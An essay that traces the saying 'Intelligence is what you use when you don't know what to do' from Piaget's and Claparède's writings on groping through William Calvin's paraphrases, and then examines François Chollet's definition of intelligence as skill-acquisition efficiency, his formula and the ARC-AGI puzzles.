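# "Intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do": the origin and use of a quote attributed to Piaget

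## The saying, and what Piaget wrote about intelligence

People usually credit the saying "Intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do" to Jean Piaget (1896–1980), the Swiss psychologist who studied how children's thinking develops. It comes up in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with human breadth of ability, though researchers dispute the exact definition. The AI researcher François Chollet quotes it to support the view that intelligence is the ability to cope with the unfamiliar rather than a stock of skills. If that view is right, a machine can perform very well on tasks it has practised and still lack intelligence. Piaget's name gives the saying authority, so it matters whether he held anything like this view. He wrote about intelligence at length and agreed with part of the view.

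The book to start with is Piaget's *La naissance de l'intelligence chez l'enfant* (1936), which was cited by William Calvin, a neurophysiologist who paraphrased the idea in the 1990s. Margaret Cook's English translation, *The Origins of Intelligence in Children*, appeared in 1952, and a Portuguese translation, *O Nascimento da Inteligência na Criança*, in 1986. Piaget based the book on observations of his three children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent, and the Centre Jean Piaget's notice on it credits his wife, Valentine, as his collaborator. He returned to the definition of intelligence in lectures at the Collège de France in 1942, which became *La Psychologie de l'intelligence* (1947), and in a short 1966 textbook written with his colleague Bärbel Inhelder. The saying does not appear in the 1936 book's discussion of trial and error, where one would most expect it, or in the opening chapter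 of the 1947 book, where Piaget reviews other people's definitions.

### Adaptation, assimilation and accommodation

Piaget starts from biology. In the introduction to *Origins*, he writes that intelligence is an adaptation, by which he means something more exact than survival. He describes an organism as a cycle of processes that keep one another going. Elements of the body (a, b, c) combine with elements of the surroundings (x, y, z), so that a + x → b, b + y → c, and c + z → a, which completes the cycle. For instance, an animal eats x and turns it into b, which becomes part of its structure. Piaget uses the term "assimilation" for this taking in of outside things, which leaves the cycle intact.

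Suppose the surroundings change, and x becomes x′. Either the cycle breaks, or it closes again in a modified form: a + x′ → b′, and b′ + y → c. Accommodation is the change from b to b′ that the surroundings force on the organism. Adaptation is an equilibrium between assimilation and accommodation.

Piaget applies the same two terms to the mind. A child assimilates objects to a scheme, which Piaget and Inhelder (1966), in *La psychologie de l'enfant*, define as the organisation of an action that carries over when the child repeats the action in similar circumstances. A newborn has a scheme for sucking, and when it sucks on a new object that comes near its mouth between meals, it assimilates the object to that scheme. Mounoud, in *Les concepts d'équilibration et de structure chez Piaget*, illustrates accommodation with a baby who adjusts the pressure of its grip to different objects. The baby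 still uses its grasping scheme but modifies it to suit each object.

Most acts contain some of both. A child who meets something new, for example, tries old actions on it and adjusts them to fit. Piaget does not limit adaptation to clever behaviour. In *The Psychology of Intelligence*, he describes every response as an adaptation or "re-adaptation": a person acts only when some need has upset the equilibrium between organism and environment, and the action tends to restore it. He associates this idea with Édouard Claparède, an older psychologist in Geneva. On this account, everything anyone does, including a hungry newborn's search for the nipple, starts from being mildly at a loss, so that cannot be what sets intelligence apart.

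### Groping

Claparède is also the source of the passage in *Origins* that comes closest to the saying. The passage is in the last chapter, where Piaget discusses rival theories of intelligence one by one, and is about groping (*tâtonnement* in French), which means trying out actions to find one that works.

Piaget first reports the hypothesis, proposed by the American zoologist Herbert Jennings and adopted by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, that animals adapt to a situation by trial and error. An animal makes a series of attempts, some succeed by luck, and the results determine which ones it keeps. Claparède made this into a general theory of intelligence in 1917. In his view, reflexes and habits handle situations that recur, and intelligence begins when a situation is too new for either and the creature starts to grope. He held that a full act of intelligence has three parts: a question,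 a hypothesis and a check. When an animal gropes, its need serves as the question, its attempts are hypotheses acted out before the animal can think them, and success or failure serves as the check. Later the whole process takes place in the mind.

In this passage, Piaget is summarising a colleague's view that intelligence takes over when instinct and habit are not enough. The view closely resembles the saying, but Piaget goes on to disagree with it.

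Piaget sees a good deal of truth in the theory, because he found groping at every stage of infancy, from the newborn's fumbling for the nipple to the one-year-old's experiments with strings and sticks. He says that the history of groping is the history of accommodation. But he rejects the idea that intelligence starts from pure groping, in which attempts arise at random and experience merely sorts them afterwards. In his account, when a problem is within a person's level but has no immediate solution, existing schemes direct the search by setting the goal, supplying the first means to try, and giving meaning to whatever turns up by accident. The search becomes haphazard when the problem is beyond the person's level or knowledge.

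Piaget gives the example of an intellectual who is no mechanic trying to fix a broken-down car. The man begins with a directed search, using what little he knows about the carburettor, the spark plugs and the ignition. When this fails, he starts touching parts whose purpose he doesn't know at all, which very rarely gets the engine going. The random phase follows the intelligent one and prolongs it, as he understands less and less of the problem.

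The example fits the saying badly. "When you don't know what to do" describes both halves of the motorist's afternoon, but Piaget would call only the first half intelligence in any full sense. The motorist truly has no idea what to do only in the second half, when he is poking at the engine.

Piaget also considers the harder case for his position, a problem that is completely new to the person, where random groping seems to come first. For example, a child may get hold of a half-covered object without understanding that one thing can lie under or behind another. Piaget argues that either the success was luck and contributed nothing to the later, deliberate solution, or a general scheme, such as pushing an obstacle aside, was already guiding the attempt. His test is whether the child goes on to repeat, vary and improve the action, which happens after a directed success, whereas a lucky one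 has no lasting use. The test is usable, but it partly protects his theory, because any random success that did lead somewhere would count as directed.

Claparède had changed his view by then. In a long 1933 study of how people form hypotheses, he wrote that no groping is completely incoherent, because it is always directed at some goal or need. He explained this direction by what he called implication. A dog that has seen a pink colour together with its food will later salivate at the colour alone, as though the meal were contained in it. Piaget welcomed the change and went further, arguing that the dog can take the colour for a meal only because it has assimilated the colour to its scheme for eating. His criticism in 1936 is therefore really aimed at Claparède's 1917 view, which is also the one that sounds most like the saying.

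Piaget's own account is less persuasive about where new behaviour comes from than about why random trials cannot fully explain it. Mounoud observes that Piaget's babies act in a directed way yet discover new results by chance, a contradiction Piaget partly noticed. In Mounoud's reading, Piaget escapes it only by bringing in consciousness, with intentional behaviour following once the child becomes aware of what its actions have produced.

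### The definition by Claparède and Stern

In the first chapter of *La Psychologie de l'intelligence*, Piaget discusses a definition of intelligence that is very close to the saying, though in more technical words. He reports that some psychologists, including Claparède and the German William Stern, define intelligence as mental adaptation to new circumstances. Claparède contrasted it with instinct and habit, which are, respectively, inherited and acquired adaptations to recurring circumstances.

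Piaget objects that habits are also new at first. People grope while forming even the simplest habit, and at that stage the habit is itself an adaptation to new circumstances. Thumb-sucking, which Piaget and Inhelder discuss in another connection, is an example. No reflex exists for it, so a baby, sometimes in its second month, has to learn to coordinate arm, hand and mouth, and a few weeks later the action is a habit. If adapting to new circumstances makes an act intelligent, then learning to suck one's thumb is intelligent. Claparède's question, hypothesis and check do not separate intelligence from habit either, because Piaget finds the beginnings of all three in the needs, trials and failures of the most primitive behaviour.

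Others had drawn the boundary much higher. Karl Bühler allowed intelligence only where there is sudden understanding, the "aha" experience, and Wolfgang Köhler, who studied problem-solving in chimpanzees, reserved the word for an abrupt reorganisation of the situation. Both excluded groping. Piaget thinks this leaves two bad options: a definition by function, such as Claparède's, which takes in nearly all mental life, or a definition by some particular structure, such as Bühler's, which is a convention and hides the continuity between the stages below the boundary and those above it.

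Piaget defines intelligence by the direction in which it develops. Behaviour becomes more intelligent as the path between a person and the goal grows less simple and breaks into steps that the person can recombine, as in the search for a hidden object. This development ends in reversibility. Someone who adds one and one can also take the two apart again and return to the start, whereas a habit runs in one direction as a single block. Piaget describes intelligence as the equilibrium towards which all the earlier adaptations tend, and his definition gives no special place to novelty.

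Piaget had not changed his mind by 1966, when he and Inhelder listed "directed groping", which they attributed to Claparède, and the sudden insight of Köhler and Bühler among several criteria of intelligence. A few pages later they rejected both. They considered groping too broad a criterion because it begins with the reflexes, and insight too narrow because it depends on a long run of earlier learning.

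If the saying is read as a definition, it has the fault that Piaget found in Claparède and Stern, because it would count every habit as intelligence when it is first acquired. The objection doesn't apply if the saying is read as a remark about when intelligence is most needed.

### Lucienne and the matchbox

Observation 180 in *Origins* shows how Piaget thought new solutions arise. His daughter Lucienne wants something inside a matchbox that is open only a crack. Piaget and Inhelder retell the scene thirty years later without naming the child. She first tries to open the box by groping with her hands, and fails. Then she stops and looks closely at the box while slowly opening and closing her mouth, as if to imitate the widening of the gap that she wants. After that she suddenly slides a finger into the slit and opens the box. Another child they mention made a similar opening and closing movement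 with a hand.

Piaget was interested in the pause. A slightly younger child would have gone on pulling and poking, but Lucienne tries out solutions before she acts. He places this at the sixth and last stage of infant intelligence, towards the middle of the second year. He argues that the absence of visible groping does not show an absence of groping. Köhler and the Gestalt psychologists, by contrast, explained such moments by a sudden restructuring of what the child perceives, and would have said that nothing in her past was needed to explain her solution. Piaget's best evidence is Lucienne's moving mouth, an outward sign of a trial that would otherwise be hidden. This is still an inference, since a gesture that accompanies a solution need not have helped to produce it.

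Piaget's second argument compares his three children. Lucienne also worked out at once how to get a watch chain through a small opening by rolling it into a ball, which her sister Jacqueline managed only after laborious attempts. Lucienne had never rolled up a chain before, but she had bundled cloths and strings. Laurent immediately grasped how to use a stick, which his sisters had learned bit by bit, and he had already used other objects, such as strings, to bring things closer. In each case Piaget finds the child applying older schemes to a problem whose terms were completely new. Three children from one family, observed by their parents, are a small sample for a general law. The observations also cannot rule out that some inner maturing played a part, a possibility Piaget leaves open.

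The matchbox episode does resemble the saying. Lucienne's habitual actions have failed, she has no procedure to fall back on, and Piaget calls what she does next intelligence. In the same chapter, Piaget himself says that perception and intelligence do the same kind of work, and that intelligence is the more complicated form of it "when the immediate perception of the solution is not possible". Piaget and Inhelder go further in describing a baby a few months younger than Lucienne, who lifts a cushion to find a hidden toy. They write that the child must coordinate means and ends afresh in each unforeseen situation, or there would be no intelligence.

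But in the same sentence Piaget adds that the means come from schemes the child already has. A child who grasps and moves a cushion to uncover a toy is using an old habit for a new purpose. In an intelligent act the child starts with a goal and then looks through familiar actions for one that will achieve it, whereas in a plain habit the child does not yet distinguish the goal from the movements that lead to it. Claparède had written in 1917 that intelligence begins where habit fails, and the saying expresses much the same idea. For Piaget, however, intelligence makes use of habits, and Lucienne could work out how to get into the matchbox because of the things she already knew how to do.

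## How the wording came to carry Piaget's name, from 1964 to today

The American educator John Holt (1923–1985) published a very similar sentence in the 1960s. WIST (2012), an online collection of quotations, takes it from the chapter "Art, Math, and Other Things" in Holt's *How Children Learn* (1967). Holt makes "how we behave when we don't know what to do" the test of intelligence, rather than "how much we know how to do". He adds that people sharpen their intelligence on real problems, which they must solve for themselves because no book has the answer. He doesn't mention Piaget in the passage. WIST prints the verb of the first sentence in square brackets, so Holt's grammar was probably a little different. Some people who quote the line credit it to his earlier book, *How Children Fail* (1964).

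Holt offers a way of judging people, whereas the saying looks more like a definition. Piaget objected that Claparède's definition would count every new habit as intelligence, but this objection doesn't apply to Holt, because a teacher can watch what a child does when stuck without having a theory of what intelligence is. Holt also explicitly draws the contrast with a stock of skills, and AI researchers now quote the saying to make that contrast. The saying has only the second half of Holt's sentence, so readers have to infer the first.

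### Calvin's three wordings

In October 1994, William Calvin, a theoretical neurophysiologist at the University of Washington, credited Piaget with the idea that intelligence is "the sophisticated groping that we use when not knowing what to do" (Calvin, 1994). His article, *The Emergence of Intelligence*, appeared in a special issue of *Scientific American* on life in the universe.

The last chapter of *Origins* discusses groping at length, and "sophisticated" also suits Piaget, because he accepted groping as intelligent only when existing schemes direct it. Just before giving this version, Calvin repeats a joke of Bertrand Russell's from 1927, that American researchers' animals rush about until they succeed by luck while German researchers' animals sit and think. Calvin comments that people wrongly treat random trial and error and insight as the only two choices. Piaget had argued much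 the same in 1936. The 1994 version is a fair summary of Piaget's chapter in a dozen words, and a better one than the version that became famous.

Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a 2006 version of the article, still has the phrase about groping. It adds to the Russell joke that solving a problem takes an interplay of insight with trial and error.

Calvin's own theory gave him reason to like the idea. In his article, he argues that the brain runs something like natural selection on thoughts. Patterns of brain activity copy themselves with variations, the variants compete for space, and new variants cluster around the successful ones. This lets a person discard bad plans before acting on them. The theory falls somewhere between Claparède's early view of groping and Piaget's, since chance produces the variants but earlier successes determine where they start.

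Calvin expanded the article into a popular book, *How Brains Think* (1996), in which the saying takes its familiar form. The 2007 Romanian translation, *Cum gândește creierul*, opens its first chapter with it. Calvin introduces it as something Piaget used to say, and jokes that it describes his own situation as he tries to write about intelligence. In the second chapter, he says he likes the remark because it captures novelty and the groping people have to do when there is no right answer. He compares this to improvising jazz, as opposed to playing a finished concerto by Bach or Mozart. Groping is no longer part of the sentence he credits to Piaget, and appears instead in his own commentary.

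The English wording appears in the publisher's description of Calvin's *How Brains Think*, which is reproduced in a bibliographic record of the first edition (1996) and in Basic Books' listing for the e-book (2014). The description distinguishes being "smart", which means picking the one right answer from life's multiple-choice questions, from being intelligent, which a person needs to be when looking at leftovers in the refrigerator and wondering what might go with them. It then quotes the saying in full, introduced by "As Jean Piaget said" and followed by a further clause, "when all the standard answers are inadequate".

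The third version is in a chapter for a scholarly collection, Robert Sternberg's *The Evolution of Intelligence*. Calvin (2001), in *Pumping Up Intelligence*, attributes the saying to Piaget and explains that it applies "when neither innateness nor learning has prepared you for the particular situation". In 1994 Calvin had said that Piaget used "intelligence" to mean groping, but here he treats groping as mostly something people do when they need little intelligence. Most of the time, he writes, people have met something similar before, so they start a familiar action and correct themselves as they grope towards the goal. He focuses instead on the few actions that need an elaborate plan before they begin, such as throwing a stone at an animal, where the arm moves too fast for any correction. He isn't quite consistent, because later in the chapter he calls this kind of planning "groping" too.

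### What Calvin cites

In the 2001 chapter, Calvin refers readers to the last chapter of *Origins* without giving a page number, and he dates the book to 1929, although it appeared in 1936. In the notes to the Romanian edition, he again refers readers to the last chapter without a page number, but the date given is 1923. Authors, translators and printers can easily get dates wrong, so little can be concluded from these errors.

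The missing quotation marks are further evidence that Calvin was paraphrasing Piaget. Earlier in the same paragraph of the 2001 chapter, he quotes James and Carol Gould, who study animal behaviour, on the ability to "slip the bonds of instinct", using quotation marks and citing page 70. He does neither for Piaget. In the 1994 article, too, Calvin quotes Russell, the neurologist Oliver Sacks and the writer Jacob Bronowski word for word, but reports Piaget indirectly. In the sentence after the Piaget line, he summarises the neurobiologist Horace Barlow's view in the same way, as the claim that intelligence is about making a guess that finds some new order. Readers can hardly take the Barlow sentence for a quotation, and Calvin gives them no more reason to take the Piaget sentence for one.

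In the book's acknowledgements, Calvin thanks Bonnie Hurren for directing him to Piaget's definition of intelligence. He doesn't explain whether she recommended the chapter, showed him a sentence from somewhere else, or told him something she had heard. Calvin therefore got the definition through at least one other person, who may have influenced the wording. The book's editors may have changed it too, since Calvin also thanks several of them for their suggestions and revisions.

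### From the book to the quotation sites

*How Brains Think* reached a large public. It was part of Science Masters, a series that publishers released simultaneously in more than 25 languages, and many people who never opened the book have probably read its description on a bookseller's page. Calvin's summary looks most like a quotation in that description. Removing "As Jean Piaget said" from the front and the clause about standard answers from the end leaves the saying, word for word.

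The quotation sites Quotewise, in *Intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do*, and FindCenter both attribute the sentence to Piaget without giving a book, date or page. Right Attitudes' *Inspirational Quotations* lists several of Piaget's books, including *La naissance de l'intelligence chez l'enfant* with its correct date, but doesn't connect the saying to any of them. Quotewise takes its biographical note on Piaget from Wikiquote, whose page on him did not include the saying in November 2025.

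The quotation sites use identical English wording, though Piaget wrote in French. If several people had translated a French remark independently, some would probably have written "intelligence is what we need" or "when one does not know how to act". The uniform wording suggests a single English source but doesn't show which one, because quotation sites copy from one another and rarely record when they added a line.

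The saying was not always the standard Piaget quotation among AI researchers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 collection of definitions of intelligence included Piaget but quoted a different passage. François Chollet has since done much to make the saying familiar in the field.

In a French version, also attributed to Piaget, intelligence is not what one knows but what one does when one does not know. The origin of this version is unclear. It might be a polished translation of Calvin, but it has the "not X but Y" structure of Holt's sentence, which Calvin's versions lack.

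### Four explanations

Piaget may have said it after all, in a lecture, an interview or an obscure article. Calvin's remark that Piaget used to say it would fit a favourite line that Piaget never printed, and Hurren could have passed it on. But in that case, people who knew Piaget would probably have recorded it independently of Calvin. Calvin would also probably have used the crisp wording from the start, but he began with "sophisticated groping" and reached the crisp version two years later. He also cites a book chapter, which suggests that his source wasn't oral. Piaget himself had objected in print to defining intelligence by novelty, though he could still have made a looser remark in conversation.

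Most of the evidence fits the explanation that Calvin wrote the sentence as a paraphrase. This would account for the changes from one version to the next, the lack of quotation marks, the reference to a chapter that discusses the idea at length, and the uniform English on the quotation sites. However, Calvin may have picked up the wording from Hurren, an editor or some earlier writer. Finding the saying credited to Piaget in a text from before October 1994 would rule out Calvin as the source of the wording, but would not be enough to establish that the words were Piaget's.

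The paraphrase seems to draw on Claparède's theory of intelligence. In the chapter that Calvin cites, Piaget reports Claparède's view that intelligence starts when reflexes and habits are no longer enough. Calvin's 2001 gloss has the same two parts in the same order, with "innateness" corresponding to reflex and "learning" to habit. Piaget sets out the theory at length and with some sympathy before he criticises it, so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for his own.

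The match is suggestive but not conclusive, because Calvin had the Goulds' phrase about escaping instinct in front of him when he wrote the gloss. He had also spent much of his book's second chapter separating inborn animal routines, such as courtship and nest-building, from real improvisation. There he looks for intelligence in rare or new situations for which animals have no standard evolved response, and that reasoning could have led him to "neither innateness nor learning". The 1994 wording is nearer to Piaget than to Claparède, since groping that is "sophisticated" is more than random trial. Calvin seems to have started close to Piaget's position and moved towards the one Piaget was criticising.

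Between 1994 and 1996, "when not knowing what to do" became "when you don't know what to do". This is almost exactly Holt's clause, so his line might have influenced the change, but anyone tidying up the earlier phrase would probably have done the same. The other half of the saying, "what you use", has no counterpart in Holt, while Calvin's 1994 version already has "that we use". The notes to the book name dozens of writers, but not Holt. He is a more plausible influence on the French version, which contrasts what one knows with what one does. Whoever first wrote that sentence may have known Holt's, or may have had the same thought independently.

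None of this proves that Piaget never said it. An unsuccessful search counts for more if it was likely to succeed. If a search had a chance *q* of finding an existing original, finding nothing multiplies the odds that there is one by 1 − *q*. For the pages on groping in *Origins*, *q* is close to 1. The saying is not there, so those pages are almost certainly not its source, although Calvin's reference leads to them. For the rest of what Piaget wrote and said in a career of more than sixty years, most of it in French, *q* is much lower. If it were 0.2, even odds on a lost original would fall only to 0.8 to 1, a probability of about 44 per cent. A search for the English words would also miss a French sentence that another translator had put differently.

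The case against the attribution therefore rests mainly on Calvin's own texts, which show him developing the sentence over two years as he summarised. The wording is probably Calvin's, but the idea comes from Piaget's chapter, where much of it is Claparède's. A dated French source containing the sentence from Piaget's lifetime would be enough to overturn the attribution to Calvin.

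## Chollet's case for separating intelligence from skill, 2019 to 2024

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, used the saying in June 2024 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. The interview took place on the day that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a million-dollar prize for solving Chollet's puzzles. Nearly an hour in, Chollet called Jean Piaget one of his favourite psychologists and credited him with the remark that "intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do", without mentioning a book or a date.

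Chollet then explained the saying. He said people already know what to do in most situations because they have been there before. They need intelligence only for something "you weren't prepared for", either by life experience or by evolutionary history. Calvin had named much the same two sources of preparation, learning and innateness, when he explained the saying in 2001, and had also used the word "prepared".

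The likeness doesn't prove that Chollet borrowed the explanation. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which doesn't cite Piaget, had already separated what a system has built in from what it learns. It also quotes the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo's paraphrase of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, which defines the aim of AI as getting machines to handle unfamiliar tasks that they "have not been prepared for beforehand". But Chollet's wording of the saying matches Calvin's exactly, so the saying probably did come from Calvin, directly or indirectly.

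### How to buy skill

The 2019 paper starts by objecting that researchers build a machine that beats people at a game and treat the win as progress towards general intelligence. In people, skill at a game is good evidence of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would serve for many other things. A machine can play well without those abilities. In 1973, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell thought that chess required planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and its builders learned little beyond how to make a chess machine.

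Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill for a system in two ways. One is to give it priors, meaning knowledge it has before it meets the task. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ-test question and writes it into a program, the engineer has done all the thinking, and the program needs no intelligence to give the answer. The other way is to give the system training data. Chollet's extreme example is a table that stores situations with good responses to them and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any given video game but would be useless for a different one.

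His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet argues that no single task can show that a machine is intelligent, unless the task is itself to learn many new tasks. In his view, the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the people who wrote it. AI sceptics are often accused of moving the goalposts, because whenever a machine does something impressive, they say it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that this accusation confuses intelligence, which is a process, with the skill it produces.

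He therefore asks how far a system can generalise, or handle situations that differ from those it has met. A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs shows "local" generalisation, because the photographs are new but the task isn't. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show "broad" generalisation. Humans show "extreme" generalisation, handling tasks that share only abstract features with those they have met before. Chollet also wants the situations to be new to the developer as well as to the system, because otherwise the developer's foresight would be counted as the system's adaptability.

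### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from given priors and experience. In lightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a set of tasks is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value the evaluator places on solving it. *C* is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training. The sum runs over the curricula that bring the system to *θ*, each weighted by its probability *p*(*C*), so a system that reaches *θ* only sometimes scores lower. *GD* is generalisation difficulty, *P* is priors and *E* is experience.

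To define these last three, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity. *H*(*s*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s*, and *H*(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* with *t* to work from. Let *S* be the shortest program that reaches skill *θ* on the test, *R* the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations, and *M* the system before training. Then

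*GD* = *H*(*S* | *R*, *M*) / *H*(*S*)

*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *M*)] / *H*(*S*)

*E* = Σ [*H*(*S* | *M*ₜ) − *H*(*S* | *M*ₜ, *d*ₜ)] / *H*(*S*)

where *M*ₜ is the system at training step *t* and *d*ₜ is the data it receives at that step.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the starting system and the shortest program fitting the training data do not supply. (Chollet's prose calls it the share that these "explain", but his formula gives the unexplained share, and only that reading gives hard tasks a high value.) He illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line, where −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, turns out to be "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. To handle new cases like this, a program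 has to keep information that it did not need to fit the training data.

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the total relevant information that the training steps offer, counting at each step only what the system doesn't already have. Priors and difficulty lie between 0 and 1, but experience can exceed 1 because information the system fails to learn counts again the next time it appears.

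In an invented example of how the terms combine, two systems learn the same task to the same final level. To keep the sum simple, let *ω* · *θ* equal 1 and give each system a single curriculum that always succeeds.

| | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Priors + experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 5 | 0.02 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |

A test of skill would rank the two systems equal, but B scores 30 times higher on Chollet's measure. System A starts with four-fifths of the solution, but its training has to supply the missing fifth 21 times. System B starts with little and learns everything the first time. The task is the same, but its difficulty differs because Chollet measures difficulty relative to the starting system and the training. Built-in knowledge can therefore lower a score in two ways, by raising the priors and by reducing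 the difficulty.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every string. Ruling out a shorter candidate means knowing what it would output, but some candidates run for ever, and there is no general way to tell which. Any working program sets an upper limit on *H*, but the formula uses ratios and differences of these lengths, and a ratio of two upper limits can be too high or too low. Chollet mentions a "computable approximation" as a goal for researchers but doesn't supply one. In practice, he advises comparing how much experience systems with similar priors need to reach the same skill.

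The formula also leaves out computational efficiency, which Chollet treats separately, along with efficiency in time, energy and risk. These are easy to confuse with the efficiency the formula measures. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on his puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, measured by cost, and takes this as support for his framework. The gap is a good reason to distrust accuracy scores alone, but a cheap system may still have had an enormous amount of practice.

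### The first ARC-AGI puzzles

Since he couldn't compute the formula, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later known as ARC-AGI-1), a test that tries to hold priors and practice roughly constant. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. In another, the answer is the shape that appears most often. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to build the second from scratch, including its height and width. Only an exact match counts, and the 2019 rules allow three tries.

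To control for prior knowledge, Chollet limits the puzzles to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which infants seem to have from birth or soon after. Core knowledge covers objects that hold together and persist, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The puzzles contain no words, arrows, or pictures of real things, so training on internet text should help a machine little.

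To control for practice, Chollet made each puzzle different and wrote most of them by hand, because anyone who worked out the rules of a puzzle generator could solve everything it produced. Of the 1,000 puzzles, he assigned 400 to training and 400 to public evaluation, and kept 200 private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. For the 2024 contest, ARC Prize used a private set of 100, allowed two guesses per puzzle, and limited computing power and time. The limits were meant to keep out brute-force search, so the contest partly tested the efficiency that the formula omits.

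The controls are imperfect, as Chollet acknowledged to Patel. A developer could write many puzzles, generate millions of variations and hope that some resemble the hidden ones. "With enough scale, you can always cheat," he said. The best language-model entry at the time, by Jack Cole, was trained on millions of generated puzzles. It also retrained itself briefly on each test puzzle, and Chollet said that without this step it would have solved only one or two per cent instead of about a third. Cole's system therefore needed to adapt to each puzzle even after extensive training, and its score doesn't separate the contributions of the two.

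Chollet also acknowledges in the paper that he had no measure of how much generalisation each puzzle demands, no evidence that people who do well on the puzzles do well at anything else, and only crude pass-or-fail marking. He thought it would be better to let test-takers request examples until they could solve a puzzle reliably, and to score them by how much feedback they needed. This would measure efficiency directly, whereas the original puzzles come with a fixed number of examples and are marked on success.

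### Objections to the distinction

The saying describes when people use intelligence, but not what they are doing when they use it. The blog post *What is intelligence?* (2025) similarly criticizes common definitions for describing what intelligence is for, which is like defining a car by travelling. Chollet's formula has the same gap, since it compares what goes into a system with what comes out and doesn't describe what happens in between.

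In the interview, Chollet proposes filling the gap with a system that searches for a program to solve each new problem, assembling it from pieces the system already has. Because there are far too many combinations to try blindly, a neural network would suggest promising steps and estimate whether an attempt was going well. This is close to Piaget's directed groping, in which a child's existing schemes guide the trials. But the proposal is a theory of how to build an intelligent system, and a definition of intelligence shouldn't depend on it. Chollet believed that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could manage only local generalisation because of how they work. *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* explains his view that they store programs and can blend them, which helps only with problems close to what they have already seen. Experiments can prove him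 wrong because he defines intelligence by efficiency. If he defined it as program search, his claim about these models would be true by definition.

Patel's most persistent objection was that a problem unfamiliar to a person may be familiar to a language model because the model was trained on so much text. He asked why that should count against it. Chollet answered that nobody can prepare for everything, because the world keeps changing. He also agreed several times that recall and reasoning differ by degree. His formula allows for this, since difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the system. The formula doesn't support his stronger remark that making the models bigger had not increased their intelligence "one bit". In the same conversation, he granted that they generalise to some extent and that bigger ones learn new patterns from less data.

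Outsiders also can't easily tell what a model's training data contains. Patel described Google's Gemini 1.5 using a grammar book and a dictionary to learn to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers. Chollet assumed that it had found a suitable template in its training data. It may have, but almost any success can be explained away like this, much as Piaget could call any random success that led somewhere "directed". Chollet had better evidence from the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine. A shift of nine is rarer but no harder, so failing at it suggests that the models relied on recall.

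Another difficulty is that knowledge often makes a new problem solvable. Patel pointed out that people need years of drill before they can do mathematics, and Chollet agreed that reasoning needs memory and "building blocks". When Patel asked why bigger models learn from fewer examples, Chollet said that they have more reusable pieces to draw on. By his own account, then, more knowledge can make a system better at acquiring skills, yet under his measure relevant knowledge counts as priors and lowers the system's score.

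In the 2019 paper, Chollet partly answers this by treating built-in assumptions about how to learn as part of intelligence, and only built-in knowledge about the world as a head start to control for. He admits in a footnote that the boundary is fuzzy, and that the brain's navigation machinery could count as either. But his formula doesn't make this distinction, because it counts anything in the starting system that shortens the solution as priors. Lucienne would score lower because of the experience with other objects that Piaget thought made it possible for her to open the matchbox. That makes sense for comparing two learners, but it would be a strange way to describe what she did well.

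Patel also doubted that ordinary work requires much intelligence in Chollet's sense. He asked when in the day a Google programmer does something that can't come from a stored template. Chollet replied that every hour contains novelty, and that an employer would probably notice on the first day if a language model had taken the programmer's place. But he also said that memory alone could automate many jobs as long as the work didn't change, and that this would have economic value without being intelligence. Each answer is reasonable, but together they make his view hard to test against the job market, because he could explain a model's success at any job by saying that the job didn't need intelligence, and its failure by saying that it did. The saying supports Patel's point, as does Chollet's own explanation of it, because it implies that people know what to do most of the time.

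Some critics accept Chollet's measure but not his definition of intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" can be reduced to skill-acquisition efficiency, but agrees that such efficiency is one sign of it. Chollet could accept this, since he writes that he is offering a useful target for research rather than the one true definition.

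### Definitions based on performance

The main alternative is to judge a system by what it can do, however it came to do it. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version adds up the rewards an agent would earn across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones, and does not penalise built-in knowledge. It relies on breadth to guard against skill that comes from prior knowledge or training data, since no table of stored answers could cover every environment. Chollet objects that a single universal scale makes little sense when human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but very bad at finding the longest one. Developers can also train for any real test that uses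 a known list of tasks, however long.

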